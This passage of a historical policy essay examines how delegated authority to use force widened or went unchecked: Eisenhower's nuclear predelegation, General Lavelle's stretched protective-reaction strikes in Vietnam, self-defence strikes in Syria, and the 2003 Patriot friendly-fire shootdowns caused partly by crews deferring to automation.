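Lay sent his analysis to Gordon Gray, the president's national security assistant, and Eisenhower discussed the use of nuclear weapons with Gray nine days later. At least one of Lay's points seems to have led to a change. By 1964 commanders responding to an attack on forces abroad could no longer strike the Soviet Union itself, though Bundy's summary does not mention the rest of the Soviet bloc, which included East Germany and Poland.

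Eisenhower also ruled out some delegation that he had apparently been ready to allow. His 1957 authorisation let authority pass down to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. The National Security Archive reports that in December 1958 he told his advisers it must not pass without his specific approval to officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army, a numbered field army in Europe.

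Eisenhower was still working on the wording in November 1959, when he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense. Burr describes him as determined to avoid "giving license" to the commanders. He asked to approve any supplementary guidance himself, and wanted Gates to meet the commanders in person to make sure they understood the "letter and spirit" of the instructions the same way. Grant had similarly checked Sherman's understanding before his campaign, but Eisenhower's order might take effect after his own death.

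Eisenhower's approval does well on the four questions set out at the start. He knew the text closely, had years to consider it and could refuse. He also sent drafts back for changes, which is direct evidence that he answered worse requests differently. His knowledge had one important gap. He could weigh the word "retaliation" in 1959, but not the plan that would later give it much of its meaning. Planners did not finish that plan, the first unified nuclear war plan, until December 1960, and the National Security Archive considers its exact relationship to the instructions unclear.

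### Kennedy leaves it alone

On 30 January 1961, ten days after Kennedy's inauguration, Bundy sent him a memorandum on existing policies that needed review, warning that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you".

Kennedy let the instructions stand. The archive's chronology gives no date on which he approved them, and according to its later account, he reaffirmed them tacitly. They remained in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and no one has shown that Kennedy, whose authority they delegated, made a new decision about them.

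Kennedy did try to re-examine security policy more broadly. In February 1961 he ordered a revision of the basic policy paper, whose predecessor had first provided for advance authorisation. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, the work gradually stopped. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, reportedly decided that a finished paper was not worth six to eight weeks of argument inside the Pentagon. In January 1963 Kennedy approved withdrawing the old paper without replacing it, while the nuclear instructions stayed in place.

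Kennedy learned much of what he needed to know from Bundy's warning, and he had almost three years and full power to refuse. It is much harder to tell whether he exercised judgment. He may have concluded that withdrawing the authority during the Berlin crisis would weaken deterrence, or he may never have returned to the matter. The record would be the same either way, because the instructions stayed in force without a new signature. Under the general's plan, by contrast, the drones' authority ends at 08:00 unless somebody renews it.

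McNamara had serious doubts by then. In January 1963 he told colleagues that predelegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. The Air Force had test-fired an intercontinental missile during the Cuban crisis, which may have influenced him. He thought only the president should decide to launch. Fourteen months later he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

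### Johnson signs, then narrows

Johnson, unlike Kennedy, formally approved the instructions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on 4 March 1964, at a meeting that also covered Cuba and nuclear air defence weapons for Canada. McNamara recommended approval ten days later, with one comment that remains secret, and Johnson signed on 26 March. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) quotes his description of the instructions as "basically the same" as those Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued.

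That comparison with the original limits helped protect against their gradual expansion, but it was a much weaker reason for approving them. It relied on Eisenhower's judgment from 1959, when the Soviet Union could do far less damage to the United States.

The briefing was also muddled on an important point, which was who would decide if commanders could not reach the president. According to a military aide's notes, power would pass to the vice president and then to McNamara. But there was no vice president in March 1964, and the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency. Johnson and his advisers seem to have assumed that military authority would follow a different line of succession.

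In September 1964, during his election campaign against Barry Goldwater, Johnson said in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him this was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception", and the next day sent him the summary of the four situations. Johnson did not correct the statement. He may have been protecting a secret, or he may have poorly understood what he had signed less than six months before.

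Officials from the White House, State and Defense kept discussing the instructions between 1965 and 1967. On 14 October 1968, Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, brought Johnson three changes. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record them:

- The old orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack. Commanders could now respond against one country, and in a limited way if the attack was small or accidental.
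- The response to a conventional attack would be conventional instead of nuclear.
- Commanders would receive two documents instead of one. Burr identifies the second as a summary of nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the change essential and the old arrangement "dangerous." The chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day. The notes contain no questions from Johnson. Most of the judgment visible in 1968 came from his advisers, who had been examining the problem for years, though he did accept a substantial reduction in what commanders could do.

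Johnson had himself approved the dangerous version of the orders four and a half years earlier. The summary Bundy gave him in 1964 mentioned a strategic attack on the Soviet Union but not one on China. A president who relied on it would not have learned that his orders could destroy China even if China had played no part in the attack.

### Whether the limits widened

The public record contains little sign that the authority granted in advance expanded gradually. The largest expansion came in 1957, when Eisenhower extended it from air defence to forces abroad and retaliation, but he approved those additions together in a document that set them out. He later limited how far commanders could delegate the authority to their subordinates, and in 1968 Johnson removed the authority to respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

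The inclusion of China in the war plan is the best evidence on the other side. Eisenhower's instructions authorised retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". The first unified war plan, finished a year later, called for a massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. If commanders would have used that plan to retaliate, their authority had come to cover a country that had not attacked, without any president deciding to extend it. Alternatively, officials in 1959 may already have treated the Soviet Union and China as one enemy. The plan's 1962 revision allowed a president to spare individual countries, but Burr infers that the 1964 instructions did not explicitly direct commanders to spare China if the president was gone.

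Even on the most favourable reading, a serious fault took longer to correct because new presidents inherited the nuclear instructions. Unlike later US counterterrorism plans, which came up for scheduled review, the instructions seem to have had no expiry date that would force a new president to reconsider them. Secrecy made the fault even harder to correct, because even people writing top-secret studies of nuclear command could not freely discuss the arrangement. Few officials could notice that the orders included China, and even fewer could object to it.

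Eisenhower trusted his commanders not to exceed their instructions, but none of them ever used the authority, so neither that trust nor the procedures for confirming an attack were tested in war. Because the authority went unused, commanders also had much less reason to seek wider limits. A general's staff may ask to enlarge an approved strike area after a launcher escapes across its boundary, but the head of the Strategic Air Command had no missed targets to justify a similar request.

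## Self-defence rules stretched into attack: North Vietnam and Syria

When General John Lavelle took command of the US Seventh Air Force in Saigon in July 1971, North Vietnam was preparing to invade the South. His pilots could photograph the preparations north of the border, but could bomb them only in self-defence. By the following March, Lavelle and his superiors were using that exception to launch attacks, mostly without having changed its wording. American forces in Syria did something similar more than forty years later.

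In both cases, the limits widened because people reinterpreted a phrase. This kind of gradual change is hard to catch because nobody asks an official to approve it. By contrast, raising a civilian casualty threshold, as Israel did in Gaza after October 2023, requires an order.

### "Activated against"

President Johnson stopped the bombing of North Vietnam in 1968, on the apparent understanding that the North would not shoot at unarmed reconnaissance planes. The North often did so anyway, so the United States sent fighters armed with bombs as escorts. If the enemy fired, the escorts could bomb the air defences responsible. The military called this a "protective reaction strike", and President Nixon described it in public as returning fire.

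*Violating Reality* (Clodfelter, 2016), a National War College case study that defends Lavelle, points out that the written rule was already wider than that. Escorts could strike any missile or anti-aircraft gun site south of the 20th parallel that "fires at or is activated against" American aircraft. The second condition came from a new cockpit receiver, and it was met when the receiver sounded a tone to show that an enemy radar had locked on. The tone gave the pilot a few seconds to attack first.

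In December 1971 the North Vietnamese linked their long-range radars to their missile batteries. A battery could now track a plane using data from those radars and switch on its own radar for only two to five seconds. Pilots got little or no warning, and missiles brought down two American aircraft that month. Lavelle concluded that the linked radars were always activated against every American plane over the North.

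Lavelle was right about the danger, but he interpreted the rule in a way that removed its condition. When a senator asked whether he had ordered crews to bomb even when the enemy did not react, Lavelle replied, "How could there be an absence, sir?" Because he treated the condition as always met, the only remaining limits were the 20th parallel and the list of permitted targets.

Lavelle also stretched the list to include airfields and trucks carrying missiles, but he did not abandon it. When a reconnaissance crew found about 60 tanks in the open just north of the border, his staff recommended attacking them, but he refused. He said that even the most liberal reading of the rules would not cover tanks.

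### Planning to react

The first disputed raids came before the radar argument. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited Saigon in early November 1971. By Lavelle's account, Moorer advised him to send a reconnaissance flight over Quang Lang airfield, the base of a fighter that had tried to shoot down an American B-52 bomber. The defenders were bound to fire, and the escorts could then bomb the field. Lavelle doubled the escort. His crews raided Dong Hoi airfield on 7 November and Quang Lang the next day, and took ground fire both times.

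Moorer later told senators that he had never suggested planning such strikes beforehand. Yet in February 1972 he had told Nixon that he wanted heavy bomber support for reconnaissance flights over airfields, and that the bombers would attack if the reconnaissance aircraft were fired on, "which they always are". Commanders could therefore start an attack whenever they liked by sending aircraft where the enemy would fire on them.

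At a conference in Honolulu that December, Moorer's representative urged commanders to use their existing authority more aggressively. He suggested raising the escort from two fighters to eight or sixteen, and promised that the chiefs would not question what the fighters aimed at. Major General Alton Slay, Lavelle's operations chief, thought the meaning was obvious, because sixteen aircraft were "overkill to protect one little reconnaissance airplane."

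Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, had given Lavelle similar advice in November. When Lavelle asked for wider rules, Laird replied that it was a bad time to request them. He told Lavelle to make the most of the authority he had and promised to support him in Washington. As Lavelle remembered it, Laird added that he would probably have to refuse a formal request for political reasons. Laird had the power to refuse wider rules, but he avoided the decision by discouraging a formal request.

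### A form with four choices

On 23 January 1972 an enemy fighter was flying towards Dong Hoi, and B-52s were due nearby that evening. Lavelle sent a reconnaissance plane and two escorts, which bombed the runway. The crew radioed that the raid had succeeded and the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle, listening in his command post, said they could not report "no reaction". He later said he had meant them to report hostile radar.

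Slay instead told the fighter wing to report that the enemy had fired. The standard computerised report offered four kinds of enemy reaction: missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and fighters. Radar was not among them, so the wing's intelligence staff chose guns. Colonel Charles Gabriel, the wing commander, testified that Slay told him to report a reaction every time, whether or not there had been one.

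Slay also told Gabriel to send a full and accurate account of each mission in a separate secret message. Clodfelter says these accounts went up the chain of command to Laird and Nixon, who received them for 17 of the disputed missions, starting in early February, and never complained. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, told the House that the messages had gone no further than Lavelle's headquarters. If Clodfelter is right, Lavelle was not deceiving his superiors. But the false version went into the database and to almost 200 recipients, so anyone who used it to check whether the raids followed the rule would have wrongly concluded that they did.

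### How it came out

Sergeant Lonnie Franks, one of the intelligence specialists filling in the reports, wrote to Senator Harold Hughes. The Air Force's inspector general then investigated and counted 28 unauthorised missions, involving 147 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) over four months. The Seventh Air Force flew 25,000 to 40,000 sorties in that time, so an inspector picking them at random would have had to examine 170 to 270, on average, to find one of Lavelle's. The report on that sortie would probably have looked normal.

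Ryan relieved Lavelle of command. On 7 April the Air Force announced that Lavelle had retired for "personal and health reasons". Congressman Otis Pike did not believe it, and on 15 May Ryan admitted to "irregularities" in Lavelle's "conduct of his command responsibilities", according to the hearing record of the House Armed Services Committee.

The two houses of Congress reached different conclusions. The House inquiry held Lavelle responsible for the false reports but thought he had acted in good faith, and agreed that pilots had to assume the missile sites were always activated against them. After hearings in September, the Senate Armed Services Committee found that he had ordered both unauthorised strikes and false reports. It voted 14 to 2 to retire him as a major general, two ranks below his rank in Saigon.

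Fred Buzhardt, the Defense Department's general counsel, finished a longer investigation the month after those hearings. He could prove the absence of enemy fire on only one of the missions, the January raid on Dong Hoi. Pilots often miss gunfire from the ground, especially in bad weather. The difficulty of proof helps Lavelle's defence, but it also means the original condition was a poor control, because investigators with months to work could seldom establish whether a crew had met it.

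### What the tapes showed

The government released the relevant White House recordings in 2002 and 2003. Air Force veteran Aloysius Casey and his son Patrick brought them to wide attention in 2007 with *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. On 2 February 1972 Nixon told Moorer and Laird he wanted to be sure commanders were interpreting protective reaction "very, very broadly".

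The next day Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador in Saigon, that he was expanding protective reaction to mean "preventive reaction" against missile sites, according to the transcript published by the State Department Office of the Historian. He wanted commanders to keep calling each attack an ordinary protective reaction. "Who the hell's going to say that they didn't fire?" he asked. He was about to visit China and wanted no publicity. Bunker was to take the message "Do it, but don't say it" to General Creighton Abrams, who commanded US forces in Vietnam and was Lavelle's superior.

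One day later Nixon approved a written directive that barred attacks on missile sites until the invasion began. Even then, attacks could not start before 1 March and needed his final clearance. The written orders that month allowed a much narrower mission than the one he had just described to Bunker.

The tapes are strong evidence that Lavelle's superiors wanted raids like his, but weaker evidence that they had approved the ones he ordered. Six of the missions on the Senate's list took place before 3 February. Another seven took place while Nixon was in China. He had said that bombing should stop during that time except in the northern part of the demilitarised zone between North and South, but he received daily reports of the raids and did not object. It is also unclear what Lavelle heard about the February conversation. Nixon later said only that the general "apparently knew that and received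 that at some time".

In June 1972, after the House hearing, Nixon had to ask who Lavelle was. He told Kissinger he did not want the general to become a scapegoat, and blamed Laird, who he thought had understood perfectly well what protective reaction meant. He then told reporters that relieving Lavelle had been proper.

### Two stars or four

Officials have argued about Lavelle's rank since the tapes emerged. Laird wrote in 2007 that he had authorised a liberal reading of the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general’s exoneration gains new urgency* (2010) reports that James Woolsey, the Senate committee's chief counsel in 1972, decided that Lavelle had been wrongly accused. An Air Force records board ruled for Lavelle in 2009 and recommended restoring his fourth star. Senators Carl Levin and John McCain rejected the proposal the following year, citing the strikes during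 the China visit and the false reports.

William Webster, a former FBI director, reviewed the case at the Air Force's request. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Lavelle* (2023) summarises his 2015 report. Webster concluded that the strikes fell outside the accepted reading of the published rules, but that Lavelle's superiors had authorised them through "implicit and oral approval". In effect, he found that the written rules and a broader oral permission were both in force. He thought Lavelle bore some responsibility for the false reports, and recommended three-star rank for him.

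The records board recommended four stars again in 2016, but Congress settled on three in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The Department of Defense (2025) told Lavelle's supporters that the promotion was real and would change his official record. Bacon's (2025) proposed House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, would have required the defence secretary to make a recommendation on the fourth star by 30 September 2026. That month, Clodfelter (2026) still urged Congress to restore it in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*.

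### Self-defence on behalf of others

The war against Islamic State was fought under the 2005 American standing rules of engagement, which allow self-defence against hostile acts and hostile intent and define both broadly. A hostile act is an attack, or force used to impede a unit's mission. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and people at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent.

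Troops can also protect foreign forces in this way, which the rules call collective self-defence. Only the president or the defense secretary can authorise it, by designating whom US forces may defend. In Syria these included the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led army that did most of the ground fighting against Islamic State with American air support. The few American advisers mostly stayed behind the front, but their partners had tens of thousands of fighters. Wherever those fighters advanced, anyone who threatened them became a possible target for American aircraft. By deciding whom to protect, the official who approved collective self-defence therefore also approved attacks across a large and shifting area.

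A planned strike in Syria could require days of checks. Troops who reported imminent danger could skip many of these checks and call in aircraft directly, because people under fire cannot wait. A team that wanted to strike quickly therefore had a strong reason to describe its target as a threat.

The New York Times reported in November 2021 that Task Force 9, the secret special operations force that directed the American part of the ground war in Syria, was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of its airstrikes by late 2018. The figure came from an Air Force officer who had reviewed the strikes. A former officer who had served with the task force said that it interpreted "hostile intent" so broadly that even a car driving miles from friendly troops could sometimes qualify.

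The 80 per cent figure comes from one unnamed officer, and a high share does not prove abuse. An army on the offensive comes under enemy fire every day, and each clash may justify a strike to protect it. But this also means that the Americans could create self-defence situations by supporting an advance, much as Moorer's reconnaissance flights did by passing over airfields. The self-defence label could therefore cover strikes in support of a planned offensive as well as strikes to protect a patrol in trouble.

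### Talon Anvil

A strike cell called Talon Anvil, which the Times described in December 2021, directed most of the task force's firepower. The cell sometimes had fewer than 20 people. It worked around the clock from 2014 to 2019, looking for convoys, car bombs and fighting positions, and launched thousands of bombs and missiles, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). The Week reported that the senior enlisted member of the Army's Delta Force on duty, often a sergeant, had the authority to order strikes.

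According to the Times, the cell repeatedly evaded procedures meant to protect civilians. The people the cell reportedly struck included farmers at harvest, children in the street and families fleeing the fighting (Democracy Now!, 2021). Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who had studied civilian harm, told the newspaper that self-defence was the easier way to get a strike approved. Lewis, who had seen classified casualty data, put the rate of civilian harm in Syria at ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan.

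A low-ranking soldier can still make a considered decision. An experienced sergeant watching live video may know more about a target than a general in another country. But the sergeant was also part of the team looking for targets, and under the self-defence procedure nobody outside that team had to agree before the bomb fell.

### Baghuz

By March 2019 the last Islamic State fighters in eastern Syria were holding a camp at Baghuz, beside the Euphrates, that also contained many women and children. On 18 March an American F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd near the river, and 2,000-pound bombs then hit survivors. Staff watching clear drone video at the air headquarters in Qatar could not understand who had ordered the attack. An early assessment put the dead at about 70.

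Talon Anvil had called in the strike as self-defence, after its Syrian partners reported that they were under fire and might be overrun. Central Command, which ran the war, told the Times that the strike was legitimate. It said the task force had been using a drone with poorer video and had not known that a better one was overhead. It also said the bombs had killed 80 people, of whom 16 were fighters and four were civilians. It could not say whether the other 60 were fighters or civilians, partly because some women and children had taken up arms.

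Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered a new review under General Michael Garrett, and the Pentagon published a summary in May 2022. Garrett found that the strike killed 52 fighters, one of them a child, and four civilians. He found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement, and concluded that the ground commander had relied on information that later proved inaccurate. He criticised the military for slow and incomplete reporting afterwards. His review covered only this strike, so it could not establish how often the task force had used the self-defence label properly.

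Baghuz is evidence of what the faster procedure leaves out. The Americans had a clear picture of the crowd, but nobody had to look at it before the attack. Baghuz is not a good example of a distant car being counted as a threat, because the Syrian partners were in a real battle.

### How the limits moved

Both episodes began with a term that someone in the field could define. Laird added another such term in January 1972, when he let pilots attack the radars that guided enemy fighters, provided that the fighters were airborne and showed "hostile intent", which he did not define. Lavelle told his crews that any enemy fighter flying south of the 20th parallel showed it. When the Joint Chiefs once asked who had declared a distant fighter hostile, Lavelle's headquarters replied that he had, and he heard no more about it. His reading risked few civilian lives, because civilians do not fly fighters.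 In Syria the same term covered men and cars, and it is much easier to mistake civilians for those targets.

The self-defence label offered different advantages in the two wars. Task Force 9 could already attack Islamic State through planned strikes, and self-defence made the process faster. Lavelle could bomb the North only in self-defence, unless Washington gave a special order, as Nixon did for a five-day bombing campaign that December.

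After a unit had acted, its reports had to make the action fit the permitted category. In Lavelle's case, officers described this practice under oath. The evidence from Syria is mostly accounts given to journalists, but Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in Qatar at the time of the Baghuz strike, told Senate staff that a unit had deliberately entered false information in its strike logs. Former officers also told the Times that drone crews sometimes turned their cameras away just before a strike hit, which would have removed evidence of who was there.

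Superiors in both wars had reasons not to ask questions. Nixon got his bombing without a public announcement. In a note on a daily report in February 1972, he asked Kissinger whether Abrams had requested anything that Nixon had not approved. Ryan later condemned the Quang Lang raid as a violation, but at the time he complained that the bombing was poor, and Gabriel's wing reasonably took this as approval of the mission. In Syria the air campaign helped defeat Islamic State with few American deaths. Talon Anvil's partners in the military and the CIA objected to the civilian deaths, but Democracy Now! reports that their superiors ignored them.

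The general with forty drones could face the same problem if her staff added a sensible rule to her plan that drones may attack any air-defence weapon tracking them, inside the rectangle or out. The enemy then links its radars, as North Vietnam did. A technician updates the software so that any weapon on the network counts as tracking any drone in range. The plan she signed has not changed, but the drones may now attack guns parked in villages well outside her rectangle.

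### The case for latitude

Lavelle's defenders argue that following the rules literally would have killed his crews. Abrams warned his superiors in January 1972 that American planes could not keep flying near the missiles unless someone countered the new radar tactic. According to Clodfelter, no aircraft were lost on the disputed missions. About two weeks after Lavelle stopped them, a missile brought down an AC-130 gunship and killed all 13 people aboard. This single loss doesn't prove that more raids would have saved the gunship, especially as the North was about to invade, but it shows that the missiles were a real danger.

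Following the rule literally also encouraged commanders to put crews at risk. The Navy sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane over a target alone to draw fire while the bombers waited at a distance. This satisfied the requirement that the enemy act first, but Lavelle refused to do it because it endangered the crew for no good purpose. If his pilots were going to bomb the site anyway, it is hard to see why they should have had to let the enemy fire first.

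Defenders of the strike cells in Syria could cite the threat of car bombs. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers two kilometres in 100 seconds, so troops who wait for a hostile act may die. The Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells*, a reply to the Times, also contrasts American conduct with that of Russia, which deliberately bombed hospitals and markets in Syria. This difference in intent matters, but it does not address the complaint that the cell avoided review. The threat of car bombs also does not justify every use of the self-defence label. At the same speed, a car ten kilometres away would take more than eight minutes to arrive, long enough for somebody outside the cell to look at the video.

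The need for latitude is a better reason to change a rule than to stretch it quietly. On 5 January 1972 Lavelle's aircraft, with Abrams's approval, bombed a radar at Moc Chau that had been guiding enemy fighters. The Joint Chiefs sympathised but said the strike had broken the rules and must not be repeated. Moorer then asked Laird in writing to change the rules, and asked again on 20 January. Even in that political climate, Laird agreed to a change within three weeks of the strike. On 26 January he allowed pilots to attack such radars, though only when hostile fighters were in the air.

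## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: crews who trusted the machine

In the American Patriot batteries that supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a computer labelled objects on a radar screen, and soldiers had at most a minute to disagree with a label. The label was equivalent to a sergeant's decision in Syria that a distant car showed hostile intent. In the first two weeks of the war, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen, and the pilot of another jet fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to him.

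Patriot is an Army system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where soldiers watch the screens. A battalion headquarters directs several batteries. In Iraq, Patriot crews had orders to stop ballistic missiles, but not to hunt aircraft. They could also defend their batteries against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

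### Automatic and semi-automatic

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to fight off a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where objects are easier to mistake for one another. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode handled ambiguous cases too poorly to be used against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode.

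The Army later upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and their apparent success gave the Army confidence in that mode. The Army then cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that developers and users reached the position of 2003 "by degrees". This resembles envelope creep, except that what grew was the machine's share of the decision.

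### The Tornado

At 2.48 in the morning on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile killed both its crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at the soldiers. An electronic identification query got no reply, and the soldiers fired in self-defence.

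The computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered such queries. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit a jet beginning its descent, because they covered the many types of missile available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The soldiers therefore saw little of the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise the Tornado.

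The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. It is also unclear which mode the system was in. The board wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests a deliberate act, but Hawley's account implies that the system was in automatic mode.

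American investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense," had followed the procedures and rules of engagement, and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 50 kilometres south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, thought the pilot had done the right thing and may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one (Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*).

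It remains unclear what the battery's screens showed or how long its soldiers had to react. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a brief item on a military news site, reported that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, the crew still had a veto, but nobody was at the screens to use it.

Other pilots had also stopped relying on the crews. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the military analyst Benjamin Lambeth's account of airmen who found a Patriot radar locked on to them. They released strips of radar-reflecting material, manoeuvred hard and asked the radar planes to make the battery break its lock.

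### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before any engagement.

Just after midnight on 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley writes that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The error differed from the one in the Tornado case, where the computer had mislabeled a real aircraft.

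*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station that relied partly on unnamed sources, reports that the soldiers saw a highly credible-looking missile symbol, that several batteries appeared to be tracking it, and that the computer predicted it would land on one of them, Echo Battery. The battalion's own screens showed the missile too. But if the radars were interfering with one another, their agreement was poor confirmation that the missile was real.

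The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Operators could have opened a display showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs's sources say the launch came before anyone could check it. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile, found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18, and killed him.

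Alpha Battery, about 160 kilometres to the south, then saw White's lead aircraft labelled as a missile on its screens. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and held fire to examine the flight data. The next day Echo's screen showed fifteen missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the battalion and was allowed to fire on its own authority, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

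These false alarms were in effect accidental seeded tests. Soldiers in the same battalion responded differently to similar defective requests, refusing when they had time to check or a recent reason for doubt.

The official record of White's death gives little detail. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to a Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The published summary found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but did not explain the misidentification (NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*).

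### Why the crews did not object

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but fitted this war poorly. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken only one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would still have produced about ten false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. A crew that fired at every missile symbol would then have been wrong more than half the time.

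Hawley quotes a description of Patriot's culture as emphasising "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews trained largely through rote drills. A series of operational tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the soldiers' training or procedures. Army investigators called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

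The soldiers also had little basis for questioning the machine's label. Hawley describes the job as long periods of monitoring followed by sudden intervention, which people do badly. Major General Michael Vane, who asked him to study the incidents, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Writers often attach the phrase "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" to these crews. It comes not from an official inquiry but from Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), where he used it in a general account of the poor decisions that automation bias usually produces. He also attributed automation bias to the Patriot crews. In the article, Hawley reports that Vane complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", while in the 2007 report Vane's words are "absolute trust". In both accounts Hawley warned against blaming the crews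 too much, as they had done what the Army taught them.

### A decision that nobody made

The rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. Whoever wrote that rule could assume that soldiers would make sure the object was a missile. The soldiers could assume that the computer's criteria were sound and that their commanders had already decided what to do when the symbol appeared. These assumptions weren't foolish, but if everyone relied on them, nobody would ask whether a friendly jet descending to its base could meet the criteria. American investigators found that the crew had obeyed the rules, but everyone could do so without anyone carefully judging whether the Tornado was a missile.

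Hawley provides direct evidence for part of this. He found that Patriot's developers had assumed operators would compensate for its known classification errors, and that no test had verified this assumption. The evidence about the commanders is less direct. On 5 April Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, said that his side had taken every measure to avoid such incidents (Burnham, in *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated*). Yet a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody had passed this on to the units supporting the Marines from Kuwait.

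The same gap appeared in the F/A-18 shootdown. The tactical director thought he was leaving the decision to fire until later, but the launchers were set to automatic, so his order made them fire. Commanders had introduced the standby step to add human judgment, but it worked only if the person giving the order knew which mode the batteries were in.

Systems like Patriot officially had to operate under "positive human control", but this requirement did little to close the gap. Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term, and in his experience, developers and commanders thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls would satisfy it.

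The general with forty drones could make her plan worse in this way by adding a safeguard, such as a lieutenant who watches the mission and can abort it. She might accept a wider target description because she expects him to catch mistakes, while he might let doubtful attacks proceed because a general has approved the description. Before signing, she needs to find out how many bad attacks he can stop.

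### Was deference the main cause?

Much of the evidence points to faulty equipment and design. The British board listed eight groups of contributing factors, and only one, firing doctrine and training, directly concerned the crew's readiness to trust the system. A working reply from the Tornado's encrypted identification equipment would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls, putting poor identification first, weak sharing of the air picture second and Patriot's automatic operation third. It noted that the identification system had performed badly in many exercises before the war.

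The crews' conduct also fits poorly with blind obedience. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. Launchers on standby would have prevented some shots, and many false tracks may have looked unconvincing, but soldiers who believed every track would probably have fired far more often than they did.

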